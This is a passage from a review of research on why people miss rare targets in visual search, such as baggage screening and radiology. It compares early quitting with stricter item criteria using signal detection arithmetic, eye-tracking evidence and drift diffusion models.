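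Searching for another second is worthwhile if the chance of finding the target in that second, multiplied by the harm of missing it, is greater than the value of the second. If all places are equally likely to hold the target and equally quick to check, a search that is worth starting is worth continuing until the target is found or every place has been checked. Each empty place makes it less likely that there is a target, but it also leaves fewer places where one could be, so the chance of finding it in the next second rises slightly.

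Stopping partway makes more sense for someone who checks the likeliest places first. Suppose a full search takes seven seconds and would find 40% of targets in the first second, 25% in the next, and then 15%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%. The chance of success in each second, if the search has found nothing so far, is:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% prevalence | 20% | 16% | 11% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
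| 5% prevalence | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If missing a target is as bad as losing 100 seconds, another second of searching is worthwhile when it has more than a 1% chance of finding the target. The searcher should then use all seven seconds at 50% prevalence, but only two at 5%, which means missing 35% of the targets. If a miss is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds, the searcher should use all seven at 5% too. Like a stricter criterion, stopping early is reasonable only if misses are not too serious.

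*Towards an optimal decision strategy of visual search* (Chen and Perona, 2014) treats the problem more generally, with an ideal searcher that chooses at every moment whether to answer "present", answer "absent" or wait. Waiting is best only when the penalty for the extra time plus the risk expected afterwards is lower than the risk of answering now.

Fanshawe compared his formula with two studies by Reed and colleagues, in each of which 22 experienced radiologists examined chest X-rays. Half the X-rays showed abnormalities, but the researchers told the radiologists that the figure was 30%, 50% or 73%. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected 30%, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73%. These times are consistent with radiologists stopping once the probability of disease falls just below 20%, after checking about half the image when they expected 30%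 and nearly all of it when they expected 73%. But Fanshawe inferred how much of the image they checked from the times alone, assuming that radiologists search at a constant speed and always stop at the same probability.

Other evidence suggests people are not such good judges of when to stop. Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues (2023), in *Excessive Searching in Visual Search*, asked volunteers to find a line at a particular angle in a large grid of other lines. To estimate how much people needed extra time, they measured how much accuracy fell when the display lasted only a fifth of a second. This drop in accuracy did not predict how long people searched before giving up when they had unlimited time.

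### Targets that appear early or late

Chun and Wolfe's rule depends on people learning that they have missed something, which seldom happens outside a laboratory. Someone who doesn't find the scissors in a drawer will usually assume they aren't there. But people do know how long their successful searches took, and Becker and colleagues suspected that searchers use these times to decide when to give up.

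This was difficult to test because making a target easier to find normally means changing how it looks, which could also change which items people inspect. Becker and colleagues instead varied when the target appeared. Volunteers searched 24 small, dim red rings, each with a tiny gap, for one with the gap at the top. Every display began without one. On trials with a target, the computer waited two seconds in one block and four in another, then turned every ring into a target during the volunteer's next eye movement, so that the volunteer was sure to land on one. During the following eye movement, it changed all the rings back except that one. Volunteers did not notice the switch and were not told whether their answers were right.

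In the first experiment, half the trials had a target, and the 38 volunteers searched empty displays for about 0.65 seconds less in the two-second block than in the four-second block. In the second experiment, 80% of trials had a target, and the difference for 37 new volunteers was about 1.1 seconds. Both blocks used the same kind of empty display, so people's experience of finding targets must have changed how long they searched.

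A separate group did an ordinary version of the task, with the target present from the start. They took about 6 seconds to find a target and 12 seconds to give up on an empty display. In the two-second block of the second experiment, people gave up more than 3 seconds (about 25%) sooner than this group did.

Eye tracking showed that people also inspected fewer items in the two-second block. In the second experiment, they looked at 77% of the rings on empty displays, compared with 81% in the four-second block. The difference was similar in the first experiment but narrowly missed statistical significance. The average look at a ring was equally long in both blocks of the first experiment, and about 13 milliseconds shorter in the two-second block of the second experiment. So people mainly changed when they stopped, though some may also have dismissed each ring a little faster. But 4 percentage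 points is only about one of the 24 rings, and a single look lasted about a third of a second, so inspecting one ring fewer can't explain a whole second. People probably also spent less time going back to rings they had already seen. A quitting signal that builds up over time could explain this reduced revisiting more easily than a list of items to inspect once each.

A third experiment kept the average delay at three seconds but made it nearly constant for some volunteers and variable for others. The two groups gave up after about the same time, even though it makes sense to search longer when targets sometimes turn up late. People seem to notice how long it usually takes to find a target, but not how much that time varies.

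Becker and colleagues used common targets and a slow task in which almost nothing guided the eye, so the effect may be smaller in other searches. If the effect also occurs with rare targets, early stopping could reinforce itself. Someone who always gives up after two seconds will find only targets that take less time than that, and may conclude that two seconds is long enough.

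## Can error rates and response times tell the two explanations apart?

When targets are rare, the measured criterion, c, goes up and "absent" answers get faster. A stricter item criterion can raise c, but so can stopping the search early. The faster answers could come from a lower quitting threshold or from judging each item faster. To separate the explanations, researchers must look at several measures together or design searches in which the explanations predict different results.

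### How early stopping raises the measured criterion

To find a target, a searcher has to inspect it and then recognise it. Let s be the share of items that the searcher inspects before giving up, and h the chance of recognising a target on inspecting it. If the target is equally likely to be any of the items, the hit rate is about:

H = s × h

A lower quitting threshold reduces s, the probability that the searcher inspects the target before stopping. A stricter item criterion reduces h, the probability that the searcher reports the target after inspecting it. The hit rate is the product of s and h, so we can't tell from the hit rate alone which one fell.

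False alarms depend on s too, because each inspected item is a chance to make a mistake. If a display has n items and the searcher has a probability f of mistaking any inspected one for a target, the false-alarm rate is:

F = 1 − (1 − f)^(n × s)

Suppose a display has 20 items, h is 95% and f is 0.2%. A searcher who inspects 19 of the 20 items has a c of 0.24. If the same searcher stops after 14 items, c rises to 0.75, even though the evidence needed to call an item a target hasn't changed.

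The table compares this searcher with two others who miss just as many targets. One still inspects 19 items but demands more evidence, so that h drops to 70%. The other changes a little in both ways. (The figures assume that the evidence from a single item follows two bell curves of equal width, as in standard signal detection theory.)

| | Share inspected (s) | Chance of recognising an inspected target (h) | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
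|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 95% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 3.1 | 0.24 |
| Stops sooner | 70% | 95% | 33.5% | 2.8% | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| Demands more evidence | 95% | 70% | 33.5% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.41 |
| Does some of both | 80% | 83% | 33.5% | 0.29% | 3.2 | 1.17 |

Stopping sooner lowers d′ from 3.1 to 2.3, because to searchers who don't inspect the target, the display looks the same as one with no target. The stable d′ in the meta-analyses is therefore evidence against early stopping as the sole cause of the extra misses.

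A nearly unchanged d′ doesn't rule out early stopping as a partial cause. In this example, a stricter item criterion alone raises d′, which can roughly offset the drop from stopping earlier. The searcher in the last row has almost the same d′ as at the start, but the earlier stop alone would have raised the miss rate to 24%, and the stricter criterion alone to 21%.

False alarms distinguish the two explanations more clearly. Stopping early prevents only the false alarms that the skipped items would have caused, while demanding much more evidence prevents nearly all of them. In Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, hits fell by a little under a quarter between 50% and 2% prevalence. If early stopping were the only cause, false alarms should have fallen by about the same proportion, from 0.70% to 0.54%. They fell to 0.06%, so the volunteers must also have become less willing to answer "present".

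### The trouble with very few false alarms

That comparison depends on very few false alarms. Each of the ten volunteers saw 100 displays without a target in the 50% block and 980 in the 2% block, so the false-alarm rates amount to about seven false alarms by the whole group at 50% prevalence and six at 2%. At least three volunteers made none at 50%, and at least four made none at 2%.

If an observer makes no false alarms, d′ and c can't be calculated, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common solution is to replace the false-alarm rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of displays without a target, as if the observer had made half a false alarm. Caruso and colleagues used this rule in their meta-analysis when they calculated d′ and c from raw data.

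The correction depends on the length of the block, and experimenters usually make low-prevalence blocks longer so that they contain enough targets. Take an observer who makes no false alarms in either of Fleck and Mitroff's blocks and has the group's average miss rates:

| Prevalence | Displays without a target | Misses | Corrected false-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 10% | 0.5% | 3.9 | 0.65 |
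| 2% | 980 | 31% | 0.05% | 3.8 | 1.39 |

The apparent stability of sensitivity (d′) comes entirely from the longer block. Together with a criterion (c) that seems to have more than doubled, it would usually be taken as evidence for a stricter criterion. If both blocks had contained 100 displays without a target, the same perfect record on those displays would have given a d′ of 3.1 and a c of 1.04 at 2% prevalence. A longer block could also hide a real loss of sensitivity, such as early stopping would cause.

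The X-ray luggage searches largely avoid this problem, so their evidence that d′ is stable deserves more weight than the evidence from easy searches.

The standard formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Research on baggage screening suggests that the curve for harmless bags is about 0.6 times as wide as the curve for bags with weapons. A wider weapon curve has less of its area near the cut-off, so moving the cut-off changes the miss rate less.

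If that ratio held in Fleck and Mitroff's task, a cut-off strict enough to reduce false alarms from 0.70% to 0.06% would have raised misses from 10% to only about 21%. Misses actually rose to 31%, so the remaining ten percentage points would need another cause, and early stopping is an obvious candidate. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds when people search for tools among toys and clothing. But the calculation shows that d′ can stay stable despite a substantial amount of early stopping, even when false alarms are common enough to count.

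### What a faster answer can mean

Response times are similarly ambiguous, though they seem a more direct measure of when people quit. Suppose a searcher spends 100 milliseconds on each item. Inspecting 19 items takes 1.9 seconds, and stopping after 14 takes 1.4 seconds. A searcher who inspects all 19 but spends only 74 milliseconds on each also takes about 1.4 seconds. Becker and colleagues therefore treat faster "absent" answers as a sign of a lower quitting threshold when people also inspect fewer items, which response times alone don't measure.

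Within an experiment, misses seem to occur when people are working quickly. In Fleck and Mitroff's 2% block, volunteers who could not take back an answer responded 231 milliseconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. Their average response took less than three seconds, so the difference was about 8% or more.

That pattern fits early stopping, but it doesn't establish that speed caused the misses. Some volunteers may have been both faster and more prone to misses than others, so fast volunteers would have contributed more of the trials before misses. A volunteer who had become more confident that there was nothing to find might also have both sped up and demanded more evidence before reporting a target.

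### Searching when almost every bag contains a weapon

A simple explanation of the low-prevalence effect is that repetition makes people hasty. Someone who presses "absent" hundreds of times in a row gets faster at it, and the faster they go, the more often they press it by mistake or before they have looked properly. On this account, people should also get faster at pressing "present" and start making false alarms if nearly every display contains a target.

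Wolfe and Van Wert tested this with a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. False alarms rose, and the measured criterion shifted towards "present". The volunteers' rare "absent" answers became much slower, but their "present" answers did not get faster, even though they were giving that answer almost all the time.

The false alarms therefore can't have come from people rushing to give the common answer. The uneven effect on response times also counts against any account based on a single overall bias. If people started closer to "present", as Trueblood's model allows, they should have reached that answer sooner and taken longer to reach "absent". The table shows what each account predicts when prevalence rises from 50% to 98%.

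| | False alarms | "Present" answers | "Absent" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste from repeating one key | More | Faster | No clear change |
| One overall bias towards "present" | More | Faster | Slower |
| A looser item criterion only | More | Same or slightly faster | Little change |
| A higher quitting threshold only | Slightly more | Little change | Slower |
| A looser item criterion and a higher quitting threshold | More | Same or slightly faster | Slower |
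| What Wolfe and Van Wert found | More | Not faster | Much slower |

A higher quitting threshold would by itself produce some extra false alarms, because people who search longer have more chances to make a mistake, but the effect should be small. In the earlier example, inspecting all 20 items instead of 19 raises the false-alarm rate from 3.7% to 3.9%. To double the rate, a searcher would have to look at nearly every item twice and judge it afresh each time.

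In their second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. This helps to exclude practice and fatigue as causes. People may get faster or more careless as a session goes on, but a steady drift in one direction would not rise and fall with prevalence.

The measured criterion (c) and the time people took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but sensitivity (d′) and the time they took to answer "present" did not. Early stopping could make c and the "absent" times move together, as in the example where c rose from 0.24 to 0.75, but early stopping on that scale should also have made d′ rise and fall with prevalence.

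Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects two separate decisions: whether an inspected item is a target and when to quit searching. Rare targets make the item criterion stricter and lower the quitting threshold, while very common targets have the opposite effects.

This explains why prevalence affects the two response times so differently. The time it takes to find a target depends mostly on the display, whereas the time it takes to answer "absent" can vary greatly with the quitting threshold.

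The stable "present" times also limit how much early stopping could have contributed. Someone who quits sooner misses the targets that would have taken longest to find, so the average time of the remaining hits should fall. In the earlier example of a seven-second search that starts with the most likely places, a person who uses all seven seconds takes about 1.8 seconds on average to find a target. Stopping after two seconds reduces that average to about 0.9 seconds and causes the person to miss 35% of the targets.

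Early stopping alone should have shortened "present" response times when targets were rare, though the drop would probably be less dramatic than if all searchers stopped at a fixed moment. Wolfe and Van Wert found that these times didn't vary with prevalence, so early stopping alone doesn't seem to explain the misses. It could still have contributed, because people with a stricter item criterion may take longer to accept each target, which could hide the drop.

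### Penalising people for answering too fast

If people miss rare targets because they stop too soon, slowing them down should reduce the misses. In a 2007 study of luggage searches, Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues gave volunteers "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. The volunteers slowed down, but they still missed a large share of the rare weapons.

Suppose each of the three searchers in the first table who missed 33.5% of targets received enough extra time to inspect 95% of the items, and used it. The one who had only stopped sooner would go back to missing 9.8%, the one who had only become stricter would still miss 33.5%, and the one who had done some of both would miss 21%. Misses that persist after people slow down therefore point to a stricter item criterion, provided that people spend the extra time searching.

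Fleck and Mitroff doubted that penalizing very fast answers made volunteers search more of the bag. A volunteer could avoid the penalty by waiting a moment before starting to search. The recorded response time would then be longer, even though the volunteer inspected no more of the bag than before.

The penalty also gave volunteers a second task. They still controlled how long each bag stayed on the screen, so they had to judge whether enough time had passed while they looked for weapons. This distraction might have offset any benefit from searching longer. Fleck and Mitroff added that the slowdown may have been too short to overcome a strong habit of answering "absent".

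These objections weaken the experiment as evidence for a stricter criterion, but they don't make it evidence for early stopping. Fleck and Mitroff did not show that volunteers had wasted the extra time, and they acknowledged that the result was hard to reconcile with a direct link between speed and misses. The experiment does show that longer response times don't guarantee better detection.

### Answering "present" without having seen a target

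Wolfe and Van Wert's model assumes that anyone who reaches the quitting threshold answers "absent". If so, every false alarm comes from mistaking a harmless item for a target, and a fall in false alarms is good evidence of a stricter item criterion. But when nearly every bag so far has had a weapon in it, a person who has found nothing could guess that this one does too and answer "present".

*Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013) reports an experiment designed to detect such guesses. Volunteers looked for an X among other letters. They could click on it, or press a "present" button if they thought it was there but hadn't seen it. Clicking on the X earned bonus points, which gave anyone who had found it a reason to click. People still used the button, more often when the search was difficult, and more often when 96% of displays contained an X than when 50% did.

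*Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* describes two further experiments that used a search so hard that it encouraged guessing. People reported a target faster when they had reason to think targets were common. They responded similarly even when no targets appeared at all, so those answers can't have come from finding one.

Researchers at Michigan State University then tested whether people also consider how much of the display they have checked. Forty students searched for a T among Ls in displays of 24 items, with targets on 10%, 50% or 90% of trials. An eye tracker counted fixations, or pauses of the eyes on one spot. On a third of the trials, the students could search for as long as they liked. On the others, the computer removed the display after five or ten fixations, and the students had to answer from what they had seen.

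The researchers left out false alarms that students made before the display disappeared, since those might have been mistakes about a particular L. The remaining false alarms became more common as prevalence rose, and less common when students could look at more of the display. Prevalence also made less difference when students had unlimited time. So people guess, and they rely more on prevalence when they have seen less of the display.

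The researchers compared the students' guesses with a simple prediction, the prevalence multiplied by the share of items not yet inspected. For example, a student who has inspected ten of the 24 items at 90% prevalence should guess "present" on 0.9 × 14/24, or 52.5%, of such trials. The students' guesses followed the general pattern of the predictions, but they guessed "present" less often than predicted in every condition. The researchers suggested that people inspect the most target-like items first and, if those are Ls, become more confident that there is no T.

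The gap is wider than this comparison implies, because the formula does not give the true probability that a target remains. For the same student, Fanshawe's formula for the chance that a target remains after a search finds nothing gives 84%. To be right as often as possible, the student would then have to answer "present" on every such trial, not just on 84% of them. People use the right information, but they answer "absent" more often than the odds justify.

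Students might have guessed only because the display was removed. To check, the researchers looked at trials that students had ended themselves, before any limit was reached. When there was no target, students answered "present" on 1.3% of these trials with unlimited time, 4.35% with a limit of ten fixations, and 7.45% with a limit of five. The researchers took this as further evidence of guessing, because students should be more likely to mistake an L for a T the more Ls they look at.

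But a student who mistakes an L for a T stops searching at once, while a student who finds nothing usually keeps looking until the display disappears. Trials that ended before the limit would therefore include a high share of mistaken identifications, even if nobody guessed. The raw counts fit this explanation. Students made 46 of these false alarms with unlimited time, 31 before the ten-fixation limit and 19 before the five-fixation limit, out of roughly 3,500 displays without a target in each condition. The forced answers are still good evidence that people can make informed guesses, but it is less clear how often people guess if they can choose when to stop.

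Lee and Vilares found a similar use of both kinds of information without relying on where people looked. They hid part of each display, so that 56 volunteers could see none, 30% or 60% of it, and set prevalence at 25% or 50%. Fanshawe's formula gives the chance that a T is in the hidden part when none is visible:

| Prevalence | None of the display visible | 30% visible | 60% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
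| 25% | 25% | 19% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 29% |

Lee and Vilares report that people's decisions broadly followed this kind of calculation.

Fewer false alarms are weaker evidence of a stricter item criterion if searchers sometimes guess. Suppose that at 50% prevalence, the searcher in the first example stops after 19 items and guesses "present" on 10% of the displays in which they have found nothing. When targets are rare, they stop after 14 items and never guess. As a result, c rises from −0.12 to 0.75, while d′ falls only from 2.5 to 2.3. An experimenter could easily attribute this to a stricter item criterion, although the searcher judges each inspected item exactly as before.

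That much guessing would produce false alarms on about 13% of harmless displays at 50% prevalence. This is conceivable in a confusing search but impossible in Fleck and Mitroff's, where the false alarm rate was 0.70%. Even there, however, if people guessed a few times at 50% prevalence and never at 2%, that could account for much of the drop in false alarms.

One way to reduce guessing is to remove the separate trials. In a continuous search, people respond when they see a target and don't have to give an answer about each display. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* argues that they then have little occasion to reason that a target is probably present because most trials have had one. A change in the item criterion should still affect how often they mistake a harmless item for a target. The study found no effect of the target rate on false alarms, which raises the possibility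 that guesses account for some of the difference in false alarms between target rates in ordinary searches.

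## Are missed rare targets never looked at, or looked at and dismissed?

An eye tracker is a camera that records where a person is looking. Researchers can use it to estimate separately the share of items people inspect (s) and how often they recognise a target they have inspected (h).

People see fine detail only near the centre of their view. *A Behavioural Perspective of Visual Search and the Low Prevalence Effect* (Hollands, 2024) compares this area to a thumbnail at arm's length. To search a display of small items, people move their eyes in quick jumps and pause after each one. They see very little during the jumps, so the pauses, called fixations, show roughly which items they examined.

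Eye-movement records distinguish two kinds of misses: search errors, in which the observer never looked at the target, and identification errors, in which the observer looked at it but did not report it. A baggage screener who never checks the corner of the suitcase where a knife lies makes a search error, and one who looks at the knife but takes it for a pen makes an identification error. Peltier and Becker (2016) expect early stopping to increase search errors and a stricter criterion for judging an item to be a target to increase identification errors.

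### Counting the two kinds of miss

Suppose that out of 100 targets, an observer never looks at 30, looks at 10 without reporting them, and finds the other 60. The observer looked at 70 targets, so s is 70%, and recognised 60 of those 70, so h is 86%. If S is the share of all targets lost to search errors and I is the share lost to identification errors, then:

s = 1 − S

h = 1 − I / (1 − S)

The tutorial review *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* traces measures like h to radiology, where researchers found that radiologists had looked at many of the tumours they missed.

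If people look at each item only once, stopping early can't increase identification errors. An observer who dismisses one in ten of the targets they look at makes nine identification errors after looking at 90 targets, but only six after looking at 60. More identification errors at low prevalence would therefore suggest that something besides early stopping had changed.

It is also easy to misread the proportion of misses that are search errors. Suppose observers miss 40 of 100 targets at 10% prevalence, and three-quarters of those misses are search errors. At 50% prevalence they miss only 20. Whether early stopping explains most of the increase depends on how those 20 divide:

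| | Search errors | Identification errors | Share of the 20 extra misses that are search errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% prevalence | 30 | 10 | |
| 50% prevalence, if nearly all misses are search errors | 18 | 2 | 60% |
| 50% prevalence, if misses divide more evenly | 12 | 8 | 90% |

The low-prevalence effect is the increase, so figures for rare targets alone can't show what caused it.

### When all targets are rare

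Rich and colleagues (2008) found signs of early stopping in a slow search that required people to check items closely. In an easy search, where the target stood out, the misses seemed to come from pressing the wrong key. *An Individual Differences Approach to Improving Low Target Prevalence Visual Search Performance* (Peltier, 2017) cites Rich and colleagues as evidence that people inspect fewer items when targets are rare.

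Peltier and Becker found much less direct evidence for a stricter item criterion in 2016, when they tracked people's eyes at high, medium and low prevalence. At 10% prevalence, 76% of misses were search errors. But identification errors became more common as prevalence fell, as a stricter item criterion predicts. Early stopping may therefore account for most misses of rare targets without being the only reason misses increase.

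Peltier's thesis describes a larger experiment with 134 students, 69 of whom had their eyes tracked. The students searched displays of 16 coloured objects, such as shoes and headphones, for a green gun, a blue gun, an orange crossbow or a blue and orange bomb. They found 82% of the weapons at 50% prevalence and 68% at 10%. Correct "absent" answers took 3.2 seconds on average at the higher prevalence and 2.6 at the lower. The time taken to find a weapon hardly changed, and the false-alarm rate was about 1% at both prevalences.

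In the thesis, Peltier also tested what distinguished students who made few errors. Students with a larger working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time) made fewer search and identification errors, as did students who performed better when weapons were common. Students who did better on reasoning puzzles made fewer search errors, but not reliably fewer identification errors. Peltier and Becker (2020) later took up the same question in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance and sources of errors*.

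Together, these three measures explained 36% of the variation in search errors between students. None of them predicted how many items a student inspected before answering "absent". Only performance in a separate search for a T among Ls predicted that number, and it explained 8% of the variation. If search errors came simply from inspecting too few items, the same measures should have predicted both. The number of items inspected may have been a noisy measure, but Peltier also suspected that some other factor was involved.

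How much people search seems to matter a great deal in harder tasks. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the 141 volunteers who searched for a T among 24 letters took 4.9 seconds on average to answer "absent" at 10% prevalence. Those who took longer were much better at finding the target, with a correlation of 0.79. This doesn't prove that the extra time prevented misses, because careful people may both search longer and judge each item better.

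Hollands compared 200 displays at 50% prevalence with 1,000 displays at 2% or 0%. People made more searching eye movements at 50% prevalence, mainly because they searched harder on the first empty display after finding a target. In Chun and Wolfe's model, finding a target leaves the activation threshold unchanged, so the model would need an extra rule to produce this result.

Godwin and colleagues (2015) found a different pattern when they compared prevalences of 25%, 50% and 75%. At higher prevalence, people spent longer on displays with no target, mostly because they went back to objects they had already looked at, not because they inspected a larger share of them. This result may differ from Rich and colleagues' because a target that appears on 25% of displays is not very rare. As targets become rarer, people could first stop taking second looks, and begin to leave objects unexamined only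 when targets are rarer still.

### When only one kind of target is rare

In another 2015 study by Godwin and colleagues, volunteers searched for two targets at once. One target appeared on 45% of trials and the other on 5%, while the remaining half had no target. Volunteers missed the rare target more often, mainly because they failed to identify it after looking at it.

Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of Perception in the Low-Prevalence Effect*, used a similar design with teddy bears and butterflies. One target type was common and the other rare, but half the displays contained a target. Even when people looked directly at a rare target, they failed to report it on 12% to 34% of trials. They were also slower to look at rare targets and to recognise them. The study also found the effect in rapid streams of pictures.

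These results don't necessarily contradict Peltier and Becker's finding that most misses were search errors, because the experiments tested different things. People looking for a bear or a butterfly don't know which one a display might contain, so they can't quit sooner only on the displays that contain the rare one. The design therefore removes most of early stopping's effect on the difference between the two targets. It shows that rarity can make people worse at identifying a target they have looked at, but not how much early stopping matters when all targets are rare.

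Differences in how hard targets are to recognise probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. A T among Ls is hard to find but fairly easy to recognise when looked at directly, while a tumour can be hard to recognise even then. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites research in which radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, cite an estimate that perhaps 70% of the lesions missed on mammograms are visible enough to attract a radiologist's attention. Both figures suggest that identification errors are more common in radiology than in Peltier and Becker's laboratory search, but neither shows how the share of these errors changes with prevalence.

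The effect of display size is hard to isolate. Peltier's search for weapons had 16 items and the search for a T had 24, but the two searches also differed in the kind of item and the number of possible targets, and Peltier tracked eye movements only in the search for weapons.

Search strategy also matters. *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior* compares volunteers who searched actively with those who searched passively. The active searchers were more likely to look at a target without recognising it, but they missed fewer targets overall. Better searching can therefore come with a larger proportion of these identification errors.

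People seem to miss targets they memorised beforehand about as often as targets shown just before each search. Collins and Schmidt (2026) compared the two kinds in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*. People missed more of both kinds at 10% prevalence than at 90%, and miss rates did not differ significantly between the two kinds. False alarms were more common for targets shown just before the search.

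### How long people look at each item

Peltier and Becker's 2016 study also measured how long people looked at each item. As targets became rarer, people looked at them for longer but spent less time on distractors, the non-target items. Signal detection theory can't explain this on its own because it describes the strength of evidence, not how long a decision takes. Peltier and Becker proposed using a drift diffusion model instead.

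Trueblood applied this kind of model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, to whole images. Here the model applies to each item the searcher inspects. The boundaries are "target" and "distractor", and the search continues if the evidence reaches "distractor".

A simplified version with whole steps shows how it works. Put the boundaries ten steps apart and start the running total of evidence halfway between them. Each piece of evidence has a 70% chance of moving the total one step in the right direction and a 30% chance of moving it one step in the wrong direction. If the starting point is k steps from "distractor", the chance of wrongly dismissing a target is approximately:

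(0.3 / 0.7)^k

If the total starts five steps from "distractor", the chance is 1.4%. If it starts only two steps away, the chance rises to 18%. The table compares this change with three others that might happen when targets are rare. In the last row, only 60% of the evidence from a target points the right way, compared with 80% of the evidence from a distractor.

| | Inspected targets dismissed | Distractors accepted as targets | Steps to accept a target | Steps to reject a distractor | Steps to dismiss a target by mistake |
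|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start halfway | 1.4% | 1.4% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Start three steps nearer "distractor" | 18% | 0.09% | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Move "target" three steps further away | 1.4% | 0.11% | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Move "distractor" three steps nearer | 18% | 1.2% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Bias the evidence towards "distractor" | 12% | 0.10% | 19 | 8 | 19 |

A starting point nearer the "distractor" boundary reproduces what Peltier and Becker found when targets were rare. The observer dismisses more targets, takes longer to accept the others, and rejects distractors sooner. Moving only one boundary doesn't reproduce this pattern. If the "target" boundary is further away, the observer accepts targets more slowly but dismisses no more of them. If the "distractor" boundary is nearer, the observer dismisses more targets but accepts the others faster instead of more slowly.

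This supports a stricter item criterion, but biased evidence produces much the same pattern. Measuring how long people look at targets they wrongly dismiss could distinguish the two. If the stricter criterion works by shifting the starting point, most of these mistakes are quick because the evidence total starts close to the threshold for dismissing an item, whereas with biased evidence they take as long as correct decisions about targets.

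Longer looks at targets are also stronger evidence than shorter looks at distractors. Peltier's thesis measures the total time a person spends on an item, including return visits. Someone who quits sooner has less time to go back to distractors, so the total for each one could fall even if every decision took as long as before. Quitting sooner less easily explains why people would look longer at targets.

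### When the eyes and the mind disagree

Eye tracking shows where people look, but they can also take in items without looking straight at them, especially when the items are easy to tell apart. A screener might notice a knife out of the corner of one eye, decide it is a pen, and never look at it directly. Researchers would count this miss as a search error, even though the screener had considered the knife and rejected it. Counts of search errors may therefore include some misses caused by a strict item criterion.

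Researchers can also mistake a target that the eyes merely landed on for one that the person examined. Hollands notes that people need at least 100 milliseconds to prepare their next eye movement, and can recognise and remember an image if they can process it undisturbed for at least 70 milliseconds. Peltier counted any fixation of 50 milliseconds or more, so some of the targets that students seemed to have looked at and dismissed may have received too brief a glance for a proper decision.

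People can look straight at an easily recognised object and still miss it. In *Fixated but Failed to See* (Nir, Auerbach-Asch and Deouell, 2026), volunteers could look back at examples of the targets at any time, so they didn't have to rely on memory. They still failed to recognise the target on 26.2% of the occasions when their eyes landed on one. The failure rate was about 32% for grey pictures and 24% to 25% for coloured ones. It was also about 20 percentage points higher for people and animals than for inanimate objects. Recognition can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to how rare a target is. Nir and colleagues note that the failure rate has ranged from 2% to 34% across studies.

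A second look can catch a target that the first look failed to identify. If each look at a target has a 26% chance of failing, and the looks are independent, looking twice reduces the miss rate for those targets from 26% to 7%. Godwin and colleagues found that people went back to objects less at lower prevalence. Quitting sooner could therefore cause identification errors by removing second looks, without any change in the item criterion.

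Search errors could also increase because a target's colour or shape guides the searcher's eyes less when targets are rare. Suppose a searcher always inspects 12 of 16 items. If they choose items at random, they will look at the target on 75% of the displays that contain one. If its colour or shape guides their choice, they might look at it on 95%. Losing this guidance would add 20 search errors for every 100 targets, even if the searcher stopped no sooner.

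*Object-scene relationships vary the magnitude of target prevalence effects in visual search* shows that guidance can misdirect people. Volunteers spent disproportionate time looking where a target would normally be, and rarity led to more misses when the target was somewhere unusual. A lack of guidance can be reversed. Becker and colleagues found that inserting extra known targets improved guidance without changing how many items people inspected.

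The number of items inspected on empty displays is therefore a better measure of early stopping than the number of search errors. Rich and colleagues found a fall in that number, which is direct evidence that people search less. But we can't tell from this how many misses result, because that depends on whether the skipped items were likely places for a target.

### Missing the same target twice

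Someone who misses a target because it is too faint, or looks too much like something harmless, should tend to miss it again. If the miss comes from chance variation in where they look or when they stop, they will often find the target on a second attempt. Li and colleagues tested this by showing people every display twice, at different points in the experiment. Suppose a person misses 10% of targets each time. If the misses are random, they should miss 1% of targets both times (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same targets, the figure should be 10%.

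Real results can fall in between. Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates on the first and second showings, and m₁₂ the share of targets missed both times. If some targets are impossible for that person to find and other misses happen at random, the share of impossible targets is:

d = (m₁₂ − m₁ × m₂) / (1 − m₁ − m₂ + m₁₂)

For example, if someone misses 20% of targets each time and 10% both times, then d, the share of targets they can't find, is 8.6%. Each time, they also miss a random 12.5% of the targets they can find.

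In the first experiment, volunteers searched for a white T among white Ls in displays of 18 or 36 letters on a plain grey background. Their misses were almost entirely random, and d did not differ significantly from zero. Wolfe (2024) also reports that most errors in a basic search are random. When Li and colleagues used letters in different shades of grey on a mottled background, some misses became repeatable, particularly for the faintest targets.

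Li and colleagues then tried to help people find these faint letters. A computer aid that led people's attention around the display without any information about its contents made no difference. An aid that used the locations of all the letters, but had no information about which one was the T, reduced the repeatable misses. People could evidently recognise some of the faint targets once their attention was drawn to the right place, so for those targets at least, a failure to find the letter seems a better explanation than a strict item criterion.

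Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, tested whether the target or the rest of the display causes repeated misses. They tracked the eyes of 22 people searching for Ts among Ls in displays of 24 letters, each shown twice. Some displays contained two clear Ts, and others contained one clear T and one faint one. People missed a T on both showings in 4.8% of the displays with two clear Ts, about the rate expected by chance, and in 17.8% of the displays with a faint T.

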